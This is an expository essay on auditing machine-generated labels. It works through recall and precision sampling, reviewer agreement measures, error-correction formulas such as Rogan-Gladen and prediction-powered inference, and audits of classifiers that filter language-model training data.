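Reviewers who can see the labeler's answer tend to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people choose themes for excerpts from community conversations, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions strongly affected which themes people chose but didn't help them work faster. When the researchers scored the model against the assisted labels, its measured performance rose significantly, although its answers had not changed.

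The effect may be smaller for other tasks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding a model's labels for sentiment and emotion reduced agreement only slightly and increased annotation time by about 50%, so the researchers went back to showing them. But they tested the procedure with only two annotators on a few dozen text fragments, too few to rule out an important effect.

Hiding the label may not be enough, because a reviewer who receives only flagged posts can guess it. The auditor should also mix in unflagged posts and remove the scores. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked software that looks for the same person in two collections of photographs. Reviewers judged 10 matches from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold. They did not see the score or the band, but the sample included no unflagged pairs. In *Governance by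 Evidence* (2025), an audit of 1,000 research papers, the reviewer saw the source text and the relevant legal passages, but not the AI's labels or reasons.

### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

Reviewers' mistakes distort the audit most when they occur among unflagged posts. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of the 940,500 unflagged harmless posts harmful, they add about 9,400 false misses to the 1,000 real ones, and the estimated recall falls from 90% to 46%.

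In a simple random sample of 1,000, a second reviewer could correct most of this by rechecking the 11 or so posts the first reviewer called harmful. Someone should also recheck a random selection of the posts the first reviewer passed. Otherwise the second review can remove misses from the count but not add any, and the estimated recall will tend to be too high.

To measure how consistent reviewers are, the auditor has two of them label the same posts independently. Suppose they both call 50 of the 400 flagged posts harmful and 310 harmless, and disagree on 40, with 20 in each direction. They agree on 90%. But each calls 17.5% of the posts harmful, so they would agree on 71.1% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

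kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.900 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.65, just below the usual minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions. If each reviewer had called half the posts harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. This makes it hard to compare kappas from samples with very different shares of harmful posts.

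The two measures usually give similar results for two reviewers, but alpha also works with more than two reviewers and with missing labels. For ordered categories, such as levels of severity, both have versions that count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Neither measure shows the direction of the disagreements. The *Methodological Guide* gives an example in which a model rated how specific students' goals were, from 0 to 2. It rated 7 of 10 conversations one point higher than the experts did and agreed on the rest, which gave an alpha of 0.222. The model's explanations showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable, which is a different quality. Revised instructions eventually raised alpha to 0.894. The *Guide* warns that alpha will be too optimistic if it is calculated on the same items that guided the revision, so a final audit needs new ones.

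When two reviewers disagree about a post, a third can make the final decision, but some posts will still be unclear. Suppose reviewers find 62 of the 400 flagged posts harmful and can't decide on 40. Precision is 17.2% if the unclear posts are left out, 15.5% if they are all counted as harmless, and 25.5% if they are all counted as harmful. The audit should report that range.

Disagreement may also come from poor instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people checked an automated judge's decisions about whether research forecasts had come true. The sample included cases the judge had rejected, which allowed an estimate of recall. Recall was only 4.3%, and precision was 45.6%. But agreement among the reviewers was low (alpha = 0.144), and an earlier check with a different procedure had given very different results. The reviewers had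 brief instructions, while the judge had detailed definitions and examples. The low recall may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what counts as a correct forecast.

### Separating unclear cases from the model's errors

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task. They tested it on four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how much a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two people who had not helped create the reference labels received the same instructions as the model and labeled 40 items for each task. The method uses their error rate to estimate how ambiguous each task is.

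The method treats errors of one level separately from larger ones, because a larger error suggests that someone misunderstood the categories. For each kind, it then splits the model's error rate:

error due to the task = model's error rate × people's error rate / (model's error rate + people's error rate)

If the model is one level off on 40% of items and people are one level off on 10%, the formula attributes 8 percentage points to the task and the other 32 to the model.

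GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, while the part of the error attributed to the task changed by less than 1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models mainly reduce their own errors and can do little about ambiguity. That may be true, but the formula itself produces much of this stability. In the example, if a new model's error rate fell from 40% to 30%, the task's part would fall only from 8 points to 7.5, whatever the reason for the improvement.

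The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model are wrong about the same posts. If each were wrong about 10% of posts, with no overlap, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the task. Comparing the answers post by post would be more informative. A post is probably unclear if careful reviewers disagree about it, and the model is probably wrong if they all give the opposite answer.

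Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples when most errors are between neighboring categories, and rewriting the definitions when most are between categories further apart.

### Using a stronger model as the auditor

Human review is expensive, and Dobi and colleagues report that labeling Pinterest's samples with a language model cut costs more than tenfold. A company may therefore want to audit its labeler with a stronger model instead of people. The main risk is that the two models make the same mistakes.

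Suppose the stronger model recognizes all 9,000 harmful posts that the labeler flagged and 400 of the 1,000 that it missed. The stronger model's recall is high, at 94%, but it labels the other 600 misses harmless. The audit therefore puts the labeler's recall at 9,000 / 9,400, or 95.7%, when it is really 90%. Having the same model check more posts would not correct this error.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that even a different kind of model may make many of the same errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial classifier that Joy tested. Some of these errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, but neither kind of judge would have revealed them. A more capable auditing model may not help either, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

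High agreement with people can also hide distinctions that a model fails to make. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model was one of two annotators for 50 judgments. It used only three of the five categories, so it never made some of the finer distinctions that people did. Yet when the researchers reduced the categories to a yes-or-no question, kappa was higher with the model (0.76) than after a person replaced it (0.68).

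An auditor can correct the stronger model's totals if its error rates are known, but people have to do the work of measuring them. Choi and colleagues examined 56 pairs in which one model judged another's answers to text questions. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs, by about 31% at best. No pair would have reduced it on questions with images.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. That is only about three percentage points more than a judge that approved every answer would have scored, because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Relying on Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

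A stronger model can replace most human checks if people first measure its errors on a random sample of the same kind of posts, including ones that both models passed. Pinterest compares its language model's labels with the majority vote of three people before using the model for a new policy, and then keeps sending people a random part of each day's sample. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that several judges share before deciding how to combine their votes.

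A safer use of the stronger model is to choose which posts people check. The auditor can sample heavily from unflagged posts that the model classifies as harmful and lightly from the rest, then weight the results accordingly. If the model misses the same harmful posts as the labeler, the interval will be wider, but the estimate will remain unbiased.

### Cheaper checks

Several other useful checks need fewer human labels or none, but they cannot estimate precision and recall for the whole platform.

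| Check | What it can estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between labelers | The smallest possible number of errors, if both answer the same question | Which labeler is wrong, and errors that both make |
| Asking the same model again | How consistent its answers are | Whether they are right |
| Searching for suspicious labels | No overall rate, but it finds individual errors to correct | Errors that don't look suspicious |
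| Planted test items | The error rate on items like the planted ones | The error rate on everything else |

Disagreement between labelers can serve as an alarm because it puts a minimum on their combined errors, as with the advertising-safety ratings. If a company allows each of two labelers an error rate of 4% and they disagree on 10% of posts, at least one has exceeded that limit. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every set of error rates that is logically consistent with several judges' answers, including sets in which the errors are correlated. Even when such a method raises no alarm, it can't prove that all the judges are accurate.

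Asking one model repeatedly provides even less new information. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each answer ten times. On the main test set, the ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical method that treats repeated judgments as independent underestimated the models' error rates in all 42 comparisons.

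In the 35 comparisons where the model did better than guessing, adding human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. Part of that gain came from how the researchers chose the items. The human labels did not help the method tell which of the remaining answers were right. Similarly, an audit sample can show roughly how many harmful posts a platform has missed without identifying them.

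A search for suspicious labels can find some errors by looking for conflicts, such as an unflagged post with a fairly high score. On the imaginary platform, checking 1,000 unflagged posts that scored between 0.50 and 0.80 would turn up about 19 misses, compared with one in a random sample. That rate can't be applied to all unflagged posts, because the search selects the posts most likely to be misses. It would also overlook errors that the labeler makes with confidence, which may be common. On questions with images, all eight models that Choi and colleagues tested were more confident on average than their accuracy justified, in one case by 59.6 percentage points.

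Planted test items are posts with known answers that an auditor mixes in with the others. They can quickly expose a careless reviewer or a broken labeler, but they may be too easy to reveal subtler problems. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two test items, chosen because nearly everyone in a trial had agreed on the answers. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks. Seeing the model's suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate, even though the same suggestions considerably changed people's answers on the ordinary excerpts.

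## Correcting counts and research findings built on imperfect labels

The imaginary platform's monthly report counts all 58,500 flagged posts as harmful, or 5.85% of the total, when the true share is 1%. An audit that shows roughly how often the labeler errs may be enough to correct the total, even though nobody knows which flags are wrong and so can't correct them individually.

A count of flags can also misrepresent change over time. If the share of harmful posts doubled to 2%, the labeler would flag 18,000 harmful posts and 49,000 harmless ones, and the reported share would rise only from 5.85% to 6.70%. The reported share would rise more, to 6.84%, if the share of harmful posts stayed at 1% but the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%.

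### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Flags come from harmful posts that the labeler caught and harmless posts that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the imaginary platform, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or exactly 1%. The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags the labeler would produce even if every post were harmless. The division then corrects for the harmful posts it missed.

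The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. Here the observed share is close to the false alarm rate, so a small error in that rate changes the estimate a great deal.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected share of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.89% |
| 90% | 4% | 2.15% |
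| 90% | 6% | −0.18% |

An error of ten percentage points in recall barely changes the estimate, while an error of one point in the false alarm rate doubles it or makes it negative. If the editor estimates both rates from a random audit sample of 2,000 posts, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 1.13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval, when a language model grades another model's answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of the other 94 as similar. Because the false alarm rate of 3.2%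 is based on only three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying the error rates and the selection of papers. They also replaced negative estimates with zero, which avoids impossible answers but makes the estimates slightly too high on average.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the labeler does better than chance. If the labeler is only slightly better than chance, the formula magnifies errors. With a recall of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the editor would divide by their difference, 0.05, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

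The correction also can't help when nothing is flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The result would have been the same whether the batch had no failures or many that the model couldn't recognize.

The method's error rates can usefully be reused on new material, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this works only if the labeler errs equally often on that material. If the imaginary platform used March's error rates in April and they still held, it would correctly detect a rise in harm from 1% to 2%. But if harm had stayed at 1% while the false alarm rate rose unnoticed to 6%, the corrected share would be 2.16%, and the platform would wrongly report that harm had doubled.

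### Prediction-powered inference

The editor can also correct the total without estimating recall or the false alarm rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the labels are off on average in the audit sample, then subtract that difference from the share of flags elsewhere:

estimate = flagged share of unaudited posts − (flagged share of audited posts − harmful share of audited posts)

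A random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about 117 flagged posts and 20 harmful ones. The difference is 97 posts, or 4.85% of the sample, and subtracting it from the flagged share of 5.85% gives a harmful share of 1%.

The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (label − truth) / audited posts + variance of labels / unaudited posts)

In large samples, an interval of this width contains the true share about 95% of the time, whatever mistakes the labeler makes. The basic version of this guarantee requires that the audited posts be a random sample of the same population and that the labeler was not trained on them.

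A valid interval can still be very wide. With 2,000 audited posts, the margin of error is 0.96 percentage points when the estimate also uses 998,000 automated labels. It would be 0.44 points, less than half as large, if the editor ignored the labels and reported the share of harmful posts in the audit sample. The labels add uncertainty because they are wrong for 5.05% of posts, while only 1% of posts are harmful, so the difference between label and truth varies more than the truth itself.

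Better labels would reverse this. If the false alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the prediction-powered margin would be 0.34 points.

### Giving poor labels less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the problem by adding a weight to the formula:

estimate = harmful share of audited posts + weight × (flagged share of unaudited posts − flagged share of audited posts)

A weight of 0 ignores the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weight depends on how closely the labels follow the truth, which can be estimated from the audit sample. For yes-or-no labels and a small audit sample, the best weight is almost exactly the share of flagged posts that are harmful minus the share of unflagged posts that are harmful. On the imaginary platform, that is 15.4% minus 0.1%, or about 0.15. One extra flag in the audit sample therefore counts as about 0.15 of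 a harmful post, rather than a whole one as in the plain method.

Suppose the audit sample happens to include 130 flagged posts instead of 117, and 24 harmful ones instead of 20. The audit sample alone gives an estimate of 1.20%. The plain method subtracts 5.30% from 5.85% and gives 0.55%. Because the sample contained somewhat more flags than expected, the weighted method lowers the 1.20%, but only slightly, to 1.10%.

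Over many samples, the weight cuts the variance by about 13% compared with the audit sample alone, and the margin falls from 0.44 to 0.41 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the automated labels and the truth. Here the correlation is 0.36 and its square is 0.13, so 1,740 audited posts plus the automated labels are about as informative as 2,000 audited posts alone. Saving 260 checks may not justify much extra work.

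| Estimate from 2,000 randomly audited posts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.13 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.96 points |
| Audit sample alone | 0.44 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.41 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the three corrections come in this order in large samples unless the labels are perfect. The paper also compares the corrections on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted these choices, and the researchers used 10% of the human choices to correct the predictions. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which rule out little. The weighted method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard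 formula, the 41 to 49 human choices in each comparison would alone have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the models' predictions seem to have added little.

### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to explain labels as well as count them, for example by testing whether posts about elections are more often harmful than other posts. Errors can distort such comparisons even if the total is right. Suppose 1% of posts in each of two dialects are harmful, and the labeler catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in one dialect and 8% in the other, it will flag 5.85% of all posts in the first and 8.82% in the second.

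Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning for this situation. It gives every post a corrected value, which then takes the place of the label in the analysis:

corrected value = predicted value + (audited / chance of audit) × (truth − predicted value)

"Audited" is 1 for posts that a person checked and 0 for the rest. The predicted value is a model's estimate of the true value, based on the automated label and other information. The researchers split the audited posts into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts posts it learned from.

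Suppose the model gives a flagged post a predicted value of 0.15, and the post has a 1 in 100 chance of being audited. If nobody audits it, its corrected value is 0.15. If an audit finds it harmful, the corrected value is 0.15 + 100 × 0.85, or 85.15, and if an audit finds it harmless, the value is −14.85. These values are right on average, even though they look absurd individually. A harmful post has a 99% chance of getting 0.15 and a 1% chance of getting 85.15, which averages exactly 1. The same calculation for a harmless post gives exactly 0. A predicted value of 0.70 would produce the same averages, although the individual values would vary more.

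The method therefore remains valid even if the labels are badly biased, because its guarantee comes from how people chose the audit sample. Every post needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If auditors never check posts with low scores, no weight can make up for the missing information. Posts that users reported can't serve as the audit sample either, since nobody knows how likely each post was to be reported.

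Posts don't all need the same chance of being drawn, which is useful on the imaginary platform. If the auditor draws 1,000 flagged posts and 1,000 unflagged ones, the margin for the share of harmful posts falls to about 0.23 points, compared with 0.41 for the best weighted estimate from a simple random sample. The 0.23 figure is rough, because few missed harmful posts would turn up among the 1,000 unflagged ones.

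Egami and colleagues simulated a regression using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* also warns that label errors can bias regressions and p-values even when accuracy looks high.

On real data, the benefit of the correction depended on how accurate the automated labels were. In one test, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Without correction, the intervals for the share of misinformation contained the true value 0.6% of the time. Correcting with 100 human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In a test on toxic language, where the model's accuracy was only 56.6%, the correction made the model's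 labels safe to use, but they barely reduced the typical error, which was 4.9 points compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

### Correcting repeated judgments without human labels

All these methods need human labels. Researchers can try to avoid that need by asking a language model to judge each item several times and fitting a latent-class model to the answers. If the repeated judgments were independent, harmful posts might cluster around nine flags in ten attempts and harmless ones around one. The positions of the two clusters would show the error rates, and their sizes would show the share of harmful posts.

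A model that gives the same answer all ten times provides no such clusters, because every post gets either zero flags or ten. The ten judgments then can't show whether an observed share of 5.85% means that 5.85% of posts are harmful and the labeler is perfect, or that 1% are harmful and the false alarm rate is 5%.

The standard method treats consistency among repeated judgments as evidence of accuracy, so it underestimated the error rates in Zhang and Martinez's experiment. Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, adds a parameter for how similar repeated judgments are and generally needs at least five judgments per item. On a test set with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its 95% intervals contained the false alarm rate calculated from human labels about 90% of the time, while the standard method's never did. The beta-binomial intervals were also about twelve times as wide.

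The results also depended on the gap between recall and the false alarm rate. The estimated share of right answers was off by an average of 33.5 percentage points when the gap was below 0.2, and 2.7 points when it was above 0.8. The imaginary platform's gap is 0.85, but even an error of 2.7 points would be too large for measuring a share of 1%.

### How often label errors change a research finding

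In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when social scientists use uncorrected labels from language models. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labeling tasks from 21 published datasets. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Each test compared two groups of texts, first with human labels and then with a model's labels.

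The models' labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels did about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference for 26.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time. Even when they gave the right direction, they misstated the size of the difference by about 40% on average.

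In one task, even some labels with a high F1 score (93%, averaged over categories) led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where a few changed labels can decide the outcome, so some of the wrong conclusions may reflect small shifts across that threshold. The conclusions drawn from human labels are also estimates from limited samples, though the researchers report that allowing for this changed their figures little.

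The choice of model and instructions could also lead researchers to false findings. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher could choose such a combination dishonestly or by accident.

Baumann and colleagues then tried several ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. One was confidence-driven inference, in which people mostly label the items a model seems likely to have gotten wrong, and a tuned weight limits the influence of the remaining labels.

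| Method | False findings | Missed or reversed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, with human labels where available | 30–38% | Fewest |
| Design-based supervised learning | Much lower | Many more |
| Confidence-driven inference | About 5%, with 100 or more human labels | Many more |
| Human labels alone | About 10%, with 100 labels | Moderate |

The two corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed findings by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this increase was probably unavoidable, because a hundred human labels are too few to reliably reveal a small difference between two groups. The uncorrected method appears to do so only because it assumes that thousands of uncertain labels are correct.

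On average, human labels alone did better than either correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%. This seems to conflict with a test on congressional bills by Egami and colleagues, in which their correction reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone. The reduction grew to 31% when the model received five examples and its labels improved. A correction may be worthwhile only when the automated labels are good, so researchers should compare its interval with the one from their human labels before relying on it.

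### A finding that the errors could not change

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, an October 2025 study of the verb "consider", shows that uncorrected labels can be good enough. GPT-5 made 143,933 classifications in two steps. It first picked out sentences that use "consider" to express a judgment, then sorted them by form: "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" or "consider him as intelligent". The work took under 60 hours and cost about $104.

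The two linguists who ran the study checked random samples from every combination of decade and genre, 1,454 lines for the first step and 1,428 for the second. GPT-5 was right on about 99% in both. In the first sample, it wrongly included 11 of 814 lines and missed 3 of 640. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula would change the share of sentences that express a judgment only from 44.8% to 44.2%. On the imaginary platform, the same formula turns 5.85% into 1%. The correction is smaller for the sentences mainly because their base rate is about 44%, compared with 1% on the platform.

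The maximum shift of 0.11 points in the forms' shares, described earlier, leaves out sentences that GPT-5 wrongly discarded in the first step. Based on the first sample, there were probably about 200 of them. Even if all 200 used the rarest form, "to be", its share would rise only from 7.9% to 8.3%.

The study's main findings concern much larger differences. In the 1820s, for example, the form without "as" or "to be" was about 25 points more common in fiction than in academic writing, far more than the errors could explain. The details about rare forms are less certain. Fiction from the 1820s contains only five examples with "to be", so one wrong label would change that count by a fifth, and the check was too small to rule out such an error.

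### Why a corrected total cannot settle a single case

After a successful correction, the editor can report that about 10,000 posts were harmful, but the correction doesn't show which 9,000 of the platform's 58,500 flagged posts are harmful. The corrected values in design-based supervised learning don't identify them either, because an individual value, such as 85.15 or −14.85, is meaningful only as part of an average.

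Zhang and Martinez measured this limit in an experiment. In the comparisons where the model did better than guessing, their method ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time without human labels and about 75% of the time with them.

Applying the formula to a single author is no safer. Suppose 8 of an author's 100 posts are flagged. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, which suggests that 3.5% of the author's posts are harmful. But if false alarms are independent, an author who has posted nothing harmful has about a 13% chance of getting at least 8 flags. Someone has to read the posts before the platform acts against the author.

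## Checking labels that filter training data

Most of the checking of labels that filter training data has to happen before training. Once a model has learned from the 941,500 unflagged posts, the imaginary platform's training-data team has no formula for removing the effect of the 1,000 harmful posts that the filter missed, or for adding what the model would have learned from the 49,500 harmless posts that the filter discarded. By contrast, an editor who knows how often a labeler errs can correct a monthly total afterward.

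### How a filter works through a large collection

Developers usually filter a large collection the way FineWeb-Edu was filtered, by training a small classifier on a labeled sample and running it on many processors at once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used an existing classifier of this kind, SafeLM, which scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). Scoring a collection of 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 processor-hours. A larger model later took about 13,000 processor-hours to write short comments on 51 million of the documents.

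Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text about dangerous biology that classifies each document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Longer documents have more chunks, so the filter is more likely to flag them by mistake.

Developers can do several things with a flagged document besides dropping it:

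| Treatment | What the model learns from | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing in it | The model misses useful text |
| Keep it, but don't train the model to predict it ("loss masking") | Nothing in it directly | The model misses useful text |
| Rewrite it | Another model's safer version | Details may disappear or change |
| Add a comment | The original and the comment | An unnecessary comment |
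| Remove only the flagged words | The rest of the document | Gaps in useful text |

Under every treatment, a harmful document that the classifier misses enters training unchanged.

### Why errors are hard to trace after training

During training, a language model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The larger runs by Minder and colleagues made 254,313 adjustments, each using about 2 million tokens. A document of 1,000 tokens supplied about one two-thousandth of the tokens for one adjustment. Every later adjustment started from the weights changed by that one, so nobody can simply subtract the document's effect afterwards.

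Wrongly discarded documents are even harder to trace. If a model can't answer a question, the filter may have removed the page with the answer, the collection may never have included that page, or the model may have trained on it without learning anything from it.

The most direct test is to train a second model on corrected data and compare the two models. One training run of Minder and colleagues' larger model took about 6,300 processor-hours, and one run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600. Few developers will therefore retrain a model for every suspected error.

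Even a few documents that a filter misses may affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short phrases in documents otherwise written in English.

### The SafeLM audit

Minder and colleagues treated documents that scored 3 or more as harmful. These made up 4.7% of the collection, counting each distinct document once. To check the scores, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

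| SafeLM score | Share of documents | Result of the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 95.3% | No check |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | 97% got a lower score |

Of the 975 documents with the top score, Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign (a score of 0 or 1). Typical false alarms included domain registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and computer code.

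The filter's precision is higher than 2.7%, because the cut-off is 3 and a document that fell from 5 to 3 was still rightly flagged. Among documents that SafeLM scored 3, the 15% that did not fall were rightly flagged. Among those it scored 4, the share rightly flagged could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, because a fall to 3 would not matter. Among those it scored 5, the share is between 2.7% and 39%. Weighting the three groups by size gives a precision of about 10% to 38%, so by Claude's standard at least six in ten flagged documents should not have been flagged.

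Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't measure how many harmful documents SafeLM missed, because they drew both samples from documents scoring 3 or higher. Out of a million distinct documents, SafeLM would flag 47,000, of which roughly 4,500 to 18,000 would be harmful. If one in a thousand of the other 953,000 were harmful, SafeLM would flag between 83% and 95% of all the harmful documents. If one in a hundred were, it would flag between 32% and 65%.

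An auditor looking for misses could reasonably start with the documents that scored 2. They make up 8.2% of the collection, more than all the flagged documents together. The auditor would also need a sample from the lower scores, because some misses may be far below the threshold.

Duplicates complicate the audit further. The collection's developers repeated some documents 2 to 7 times because they rated them as high quality. The software scored each distinct document once per file and copied the score to the duplicates. This saves time and treats identical documents alike, but one wrong score can then affect seven copies. Suppose a filter flags two harmful documents that appear once each and eight harmless ones that appear seven times each. Precision is 20% when counting distinct documents but 3.4% when counting copies, which are what the model would train on.

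### Comments instead of deletion

With so many false alarms, deleting the flagged documents would have removed a lot of harmless text. Minder and colleagues mainly wanted to use the labels to choose which documents to add comments to. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model to follow, and had another model insert a first-person comment based on it into each flagged document. The comments averaged 53 tokens. The researchers also added comments to randomly selected benign documents with the same total length as the flagged ones, so that the model would not associate the comments only with harmful material.

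A false alarm in this design only adds a comment to a benign document, which the researchers wanted anyway. A missed document gets no comment unless the random selection includes it, so they chose a low cut-off. False alarms still use computing time, and writing all the comments took about twice as many processor-hours as training one of the larger models.

Minder and colleagues compared models trained with the comments, one trained with loss masking on all the flagged documents (the "filtered" model) and one trained on the untreated text. All of them then received the same additional training as assistants. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. On a multiple-choice test of picking actions consistent with the constitution, the small model that had seen comments throughout training scored 37%, the filtered one 30% and the untreated one 26%. Guessing would give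 25%. On the hardest questions, the model that had seen comments throughout scored 35%, and the others scored between 27% and 29%.

At 3 billion parameters, every version with comments also resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than the filtered and untreated models. General abilities and the tendency to refuse harmless requests were broadly similar across the treatments.

These results do not show how much the wrong labels damaged the filtered model. The comments directly taught values that appear in the test, so they could have given the commented models an advantage even if every label had been right. In another small-scale experiment, the researchers kept the comments but masked the loss on the flagged documents themselves, and the score on the constitution test fell close to that of the untreated model. Training on the flagged text therefore seems to matter, but the benefit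 could come from the harmful documents or from the many harmless ones flagged with them. Separating the two would require training another filtered model with corrected labels.

### A filter designed to miss very little

O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms because they wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. Once such a model is public, its developer can't monitor its use or stop others from training it further.

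The two-stage version of the filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from research papers. About 91.6% of the documents in the main collection contain fewer than two of these terms, so the filter keeps them without further checks. A classifier reads the rest. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

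In a test on 30,330 documents, the list had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. Neither figure applies to ordinary web pages. About 36% of the test documents were relevant to dangerous biology, a far higher share than on the web, and most of these were research papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the collection that had supplied the list's terms.

The test included web documents, but only ones the list had already flagged, so none could count as a miss. Recall was 98.0% without them and slightly higher with them. It would have risen no matter how many relevant web pages the list had missed.

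Those web documents are more useful for estimating precision. A language model labeled about 75,000 of them for the training and test sets and found only about 11% relevant. If they were typical, nearly nine in ten of the web documents removed by the list alone would be mistakes.

The classifier's threshold was also very low, at 0.0105. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, this threshold would make sense for a developer who considered a miss about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues did not calculate how much worse a miss would be, but they say they preferred to remove too much. In the final stage of training, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and the list and classifier together removed 5.0%. With a classifier threshold of 0.5, the two together would have removed 2.0%.

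They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different combinations of filters. The table shows average scores on questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%, and on four general tests.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Dangerous biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
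| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 31.0% | 56.2% |

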